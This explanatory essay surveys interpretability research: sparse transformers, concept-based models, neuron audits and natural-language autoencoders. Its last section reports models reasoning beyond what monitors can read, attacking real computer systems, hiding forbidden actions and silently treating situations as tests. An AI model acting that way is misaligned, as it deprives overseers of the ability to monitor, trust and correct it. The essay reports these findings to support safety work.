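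Some participants answered that engineers should restrict how they build a system rather than build it freely and try to prove it safe afterwards. For example, no method can decide for every possible program whether it will stop, but a programmer who uses only loops with a fixed limit can be sure that a program will. The heuristic has a similar advantage because its arithmetic is simple enough for a solver to check.

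The lander results suggest that a restriction helps when it matches the structure of the problem. Paleja and colleagues' trees scored much lower with one variable per formula than with two, while the fixed form that Chen and colleagues took from control theory sped up learning. Nobody has an equally complete theory of language to build into a system.

A mathematical result gives some support to the claim that complexity was inevitable. If a computable predictor can learn every sequence that programs up to a certain length can generate, the predictor must be at least about that long. But this doesn't imply that the predictor's parts must be unreadable, because a very long program with clear names would also meet the length requirement.

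### What made the heuristic readable

The heuristic's eight inputs already have names and physical meanings. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, none of which is the lander's height. A controller that used a camera would first have to estimate the height, probably with a trained network. The short programs that Kohler and colleagues extracted for Atari games avoided this difficulty by receiving the positions of objects instead of pixels.

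A reader can also use known physics to work out what the heuristic's constants do, for example that a deadband of 0.05 produces a landing speed of 0.75 units a second. A language model's inputs are readable text, but no equation predicts how a person will respond to a sentence. Even if a reader knew how one of the model's weights affected its output, the consequences of that output would be much harder to calculate.

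Finally, almost every line of the heuristic has one main purpose, and only two corrections compete for the engines, yet their relative weight is still easy to overlook. A system with ten goals has 45 pairs that could conflict, and the right balance may depend on the situation. An assistant might need to put privacy ahead of helpfulness in one conversation but not in the next, so one fixed constant per pair would not be enough.

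### Training networks to be easier to read

Some researchers keep neural networks but change how they train them. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) removed most of the connections from small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained.

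The models learned to continue Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit that could do it while everything else in the network stayed at its average activity. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted code equally well. The circuit that closes a string with the correct quotation mark has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and a later component carries this information to the end of the string.

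Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets, and tests confirmed it. Ordinary networks of similar ability made the same mistake. Correctly predicting a failure like this is much better evidence that someone understands a circuit than describing it plausibly.

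Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. They chose three simple-looking circuits to study closely, and each took a researcher about a day. Keeping the models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains difficult. The researchers expect to make the method more efficient, but think that such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

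A readable circuit doesn't guarantee that each weight has a clear role across all text. To test whether individual weights have such roles, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. They then had a language model write short Python functions describing those places, and scored each function by restoring the weight only where the function applied, and then only where it didn't.

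Suppose removing a weight everywhere raises the prediction error by 100 units. Restoring it only where the function applies leaves an increase of 20, so those places account for 80% of the effect. Restoring it only in the other places leaves an increase of 90, so they account for 10%. The function passes if it also applies to no more than half of the text, because the test requires at least 75% where the function applies and at most 25% elsewhere.

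On new text, about 15% and 10% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models passed the test reliably, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. Sparse training helped a lot, but most of the sparse models' nonzero weights still had no reliable short description. The test is also fairly modest, because it covers only when a weight matters, not what it does. A reader can tell when each of the heuristic's eleven constants matters. For example, the lean limit matters only when the target angle would otherwise exceed 0.4 radians.

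### Cheaper methods that cover less

Researchers often study ordinary networks with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the first one's activity as a few active features from a long list. The original network may not use those features. Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, build the list into the model. Before each feed-forward layer, which processes each position in the text separately, their model keeps only a few features from a large fixed list. The layer receives nothing else, so any feature it uses must be among them.

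On three known circuits, the researchers could change the model's answer with fewer edits than with sparse autoencoders. But the features scored 0.80 on an automated test of how well people could describe them, while those from two kinds of sparse autoencoder scored 0.86 and 0.89. Being certain that a network uses a feature evidently doesn't make the feature easier to describe.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, start from concepts that people have names for. Their company, Guide Labs, built a system that labelled more than a trillion tokens, or pieces of text, with over 33,000 concepts. It then trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, which scores each possible next token as

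score = sum of the concepts' contributions + remainder

An engineer can see how much each concept contributed, then strengthen or weaken it. In tests over a thousandfold range of computation, this design reduced performance only slightly, and the reduction did not grow with scale. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation.

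Most of Madsen and colleagues' model is still a transformer that computes how strongly each concept applies, and they don't claim that people can understand the whole model. The equivalent for the lander would be a network that outputs a target angle and a target height, followed by the heuristic's own rules for choosing an engine. A reader would see why the engine fired but not how the network computed the targets. The labels may also be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. The sum would then be correct, but its description would be wrong.

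The three designs are hard to compare directly because the studies used different models and tests, but in general, the designs that need fewer resources leave more of the calculation unexplained.

| Design | What becomes easier to read | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Connections throughout the network | 100 to 1,000 times the computation |
| Mack and colleagues | The inputs to the feed-forward layers | 8 to 14 times the training cost |
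| Madsen and colleagues | The last step before the output | A small, fixed loss of efficiency |

### The claim that ordinary networks are already readable

Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, argue that ordinary networks may not need special training to be readable. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata contends that the field misread its main evidence for superposition. In his account, neurons that detect one thing gradually come to detect related things. A neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think its uses were unrelated.

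In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative responses separately. Another 7% have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand 2% to 4%. He cautions that these estimates depend on what counts as one job. If they are roughly right, size alone doesn't make a network's parts unreadable, and superposition is a weaker reason to look for alternatives.

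A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), tests the claim on another Qwen model. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activity in the model's expert layers increased its prediction error by only 2.9%, so a reader can concentrate on the strong responses. AI agents then wrote descriptions of individual neurons. Using a neuron's description, a second model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because a passage about Colorado is easier to tell from random text than from a passage about Utah. In a harder test, activity predicted from a neuron's description repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by removing the neuron.

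*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply by testingthewaters (2026), points out that these results depend on which texts the researchers used. Interpretability is most useful when a model does something unexpected, so the reply proposes tests on nonsense, newly invented patterns and prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards. It also suggests checking whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

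ESPL's formula for the lander is a good reason to run such tests. It resembles the heuristic near the centre of the screen, but near the edge it can steer the lander away from the pad. A description based only on ordinary flights would leave out this behaviour.

Accurate descriptions of every neuron would provide what Lipton calls decomposability, but predicting the whole model's behaviour also requires knowing how its neurons interact.

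### What interpretability teams now aim for

Two leading research teams have moved away from trying to explain networks completely. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith and seven colleagues, reported that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress with experiments.

Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026 in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the previous year, it had shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It is also studying models at other levels of abstraction.

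Written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what models do. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Reading a model's internal activity could reveal problems that its text does not. The team also investigates incidents in which models have attacked real computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions.

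These uses need reliable answers to particular questions, which is a lower standard than a readable version of the whole network. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one tool for this purpose, which translates internal activity into ordinary language. One copy of a language model learns to describe a set of activations in words, and another learns to reconstruct the activations from the description. Both receive a higher reward when the reconstruction is more accurate. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method found cases where the model treated a situation as a test without saying so.

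The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or understandable, so in principle the two copies could settle on wording that reconstructs the activations well but misleads a human reader. Like the comments in an evolved lander program, the descriptions are hypotheses to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used independent methods to corroborate their audit findings.
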